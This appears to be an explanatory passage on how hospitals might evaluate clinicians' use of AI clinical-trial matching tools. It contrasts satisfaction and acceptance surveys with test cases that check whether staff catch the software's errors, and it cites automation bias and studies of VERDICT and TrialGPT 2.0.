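People often do less than they say they will. Patient Advocate Foundation's *New national survey reveals gap* (2026) reports that 86% of US primary care doctors said they were likely to refer patients to trials, but only 37% had ever done so. Although the survey wasn't about AI and some of the doctors may never have had a suitable patient, the gap is a good reason not to assume that clinicians who favour a matching tool in a questionnaire will use it.

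ACRP's *Bridging the Gap in Clinical Research* (2026) recommends using the technology acceptance model, a theory that links people's use of a tool to how useful and easy they find it. It also recommends periodically testing staff's understanding of AI with validated questionnaires. These methods could help a hospital spot a tool that staff are likely to abandon, but they can't establish whether staff who use the tool know when not to trust its output.

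Clinicians and research staff may like a tool that misleads them. The clinician who compared VERDICT's explanations with others often preferred VERDICT's, even when its verdict disagreed with the reference label. Automation bias may explain why the coordinators in Parikh's study did worse with AI on some criteria. Greater confidence isn't always justified either. In the National Cancer Institute experiment, TrialGPT 2.0 reduced clinicians' severe errors but not their total number of errors.

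A hospital could measure use by recording how many matches staff open, how many they discuss with a patient and how many lead to a referral. To measure whether staff rely on the software correctly, it would need test cases with known answers. Suppose two coordinators each review 20 test matches, ten right and ten wrong. One accepts all 20, and the other accepts the ten right ones and only two of the wrong ones. Both might rate their satisfaction with the software 5 out of 5, even though the first coordinator caught none of its errors.
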